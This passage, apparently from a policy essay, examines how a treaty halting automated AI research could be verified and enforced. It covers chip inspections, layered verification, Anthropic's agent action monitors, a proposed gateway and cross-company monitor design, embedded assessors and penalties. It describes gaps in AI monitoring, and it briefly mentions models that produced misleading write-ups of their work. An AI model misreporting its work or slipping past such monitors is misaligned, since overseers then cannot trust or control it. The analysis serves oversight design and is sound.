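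MIRI's assumption was reasonable for the models of August 2025, but a government could not safely rely on it now. A data centre full of unsupervised agents would probably not make much progress yet, but a few dozen experts using the same agents might, and they would not need to train a large model first. An agreement signed today would therefore need some control over inference, at least wherever such experts work.

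### What inspectors can check now

Inspectors at a data centre can already count its chips and often tell whether they are training a model or running one. Scher and colleagues think physical access is probably necessary for now, because the security features of existing chips are too limited for remote checks. They also warn against monitoring only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

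Reliable checks without on-site inspectors need new hardware. Weaker monitoring devices could be ready in months, but secure ones may take two to five years to develop. Making enough new chips that contain them might take about four more years. Scher and colleagues hope governments could instead fit the devices to existing chips in one or two years, provided they had already located the chips. The whole process would therefore take three to nine years.

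For chip monitoring, Scher and colleagues draw on two July 2025 publications, a report from the Oxford Martin School and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Some of this technology does not exist yet or still needs testing against a determined opponent.

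With several layers, no single one has to be very good. If each of the six caught only 30% of violations, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch 88%. Automated research weakens this arrangement because the hardware layers are best at recognising large workloads, and the personnel layers work less well when fewer people know what a project is doing. If only two layers still worked, they would catch 51%.

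### Reading what the agents do

Finding out whether a running model is doing research requires examining its work. Anthropic already examines its own agents' work, though for a different purpose. One monitoring system checks the agents' actions before they happen. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, IT之家 reports. Another system reviews finished work, selects about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and passes the 50 or so most serious ones to people.

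AI systems thus do nearly all the reading, so inference monitoring is technically possible even across a huge number of tasks. But Anthropic's monitors look for dangerous actions, which don't include research the company ordered. A treaty's monitors would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming. They would also have to read some of the company's most valuable secrets, and each government would want to be sure its rival had not tampered with the monitors.

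Ginns and colleagues propose a stricter system for companies that let AI do research. The AI could act only through a gateway, ordinary software that records every action, allows only the kinds of action people have approved, and can stop any action immediately. Changing the next model's training process, or the tests it must pass, would require a written justification and human approval. A monitor from a second AI company would check everything non-routine and report to an outside panel. Only a person on that panel could lift a stop, and creating a successor model would always require a person's consent.

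They tried the design on paper against five hypothetical incidents, and it would have stopped three before they took effect, which is a modest result. They propose it for a world without a moratorium because they see no agreement on one in sight, but the gateway's records would also be useful under a ban. A copy kept outside the company would show which steps people took and which the AI took, without relying on misleading write-ups like those Epoch's models produced. The records would cover only work that passed through the gateway, so inspectors would still need a full register of the company's chips.

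### Assessors inside the companies

Until governments agree on inspections, outside assessors who work inside AI companies can do some of the inspecting. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold in the public version of its August risk report. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

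The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. If a treaty required a halt at the same point, the halt would depend on whether the right number was 1.97 or 2.0, when reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9. Negotiators would do better to set a lower figure, such as 1.5, and accept that the halt might sometimes begin too early.

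Inside access also reveals disagreements that the public would otherwise miss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made 32 weeks' worth of progress in the meantime.

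Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on redacted material, but a Chinese official reading the report would have to take those conclusions on trust. Treaty inspectors would have the same difficulty sharing their evidence, since the clearest proof that a company has found a better training method is often the method itself.

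The arrangement is spreading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a separate risk assessment. A permanent team the size of METR's at each of a dozen companies would take only 30 people. But assessors can't order a company to stop, and under a voluntary arrangement they need the company's consent for access.

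### Who would punish a violation

The plans offer penalties from the loss of a licence to a missile strike, and give the decision to very different people.

| Measure | Plan | Who decides | Effect on AI research without a large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of licences, deletion of AI systems, criminal charges | ControlAI's regulator brief | National regulator, and courts for criminal charges | Could stop it, with proof that AIs were improving AIs |
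| Refusal to renew a chip's licence to run | *Keep the Future Human* | Remote governor, by default the chip's seller | Limits only the amount |
| Court order against dangerous training or inference | *Keep the Future Human* | Judge | Could stop it, if an outsider learned of it in time |
| Challenge inspection | MIRI's draft | Executive Council, by consensus | Could uncover it |
| Halt to a model's development | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes make the finding; governments enforce it | Unclear, since existing models may keep running |
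| Sanctions | MIRI's draft | Executive Council calls for them; member states impose them | Could deter it, with evidence |
| Sabotage | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Any rival state | Main target |
| Military action | MIRI's draft | Any member state; the council reviews it afterwards | Requires evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence |
| | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Any rival state | Possible if sabotage fails |
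| Publication of findings | METR's assessment at Anthropic | Assessor, subject to the company's redactions | Public pressure only |

MIRI's draft requires the least agreement for the harshest measures. The United States could veto an inspection of an American data centre but not a Chinese attack on it. That could push a government towards force because it had no peaceful way to settle its suspicions. Letting a simple majority order inspections, as MIRI's earlier treaty draft did, would reduce this danger.

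For automated research, the main difficulty is the low chance of detection. A penalty deters a violator who weighs costs and benefits only if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

The less often inspectors catch violations, the larger the penalty has to be to deter them. If they catch one in twenty, the penalty has to be worth twenty times the gain. A fine could outweigh what a company expects to earn from a slightly better chatbot, but it could hardly outweigh what a state expects to gain from a decisive lead in AI. This is one reason that MIRI's draft and *Superintelligence Strategy* both include the threat of force.

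However, harsher penalties also make false alarms more harmful. Suppose that ten of 1,000 data centres are doing forbidden research, and that a monitoring system flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag nine data centres and wrongly flag about 50, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct. That is accurate enough to justify an inspection, but not nearly accurate enough for an attack.

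Governments could therefore respond first with steps they can reverse. A regulator might order a company to suspend its research agents for a week while inspectors read the records and interview staff. This would delay a guilty company while investigators gathered evidence for stronger action, and the government could compensate an innocent one for the lost work. No plan gives an international body the power to order such a suspension on suspicion alone. MIRI's draft comes closest, since it requires operators to switch off chips when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. But if inspectors can see that the chips are running an old model, they may have no grounds to switch them off, even if the model is doing research.
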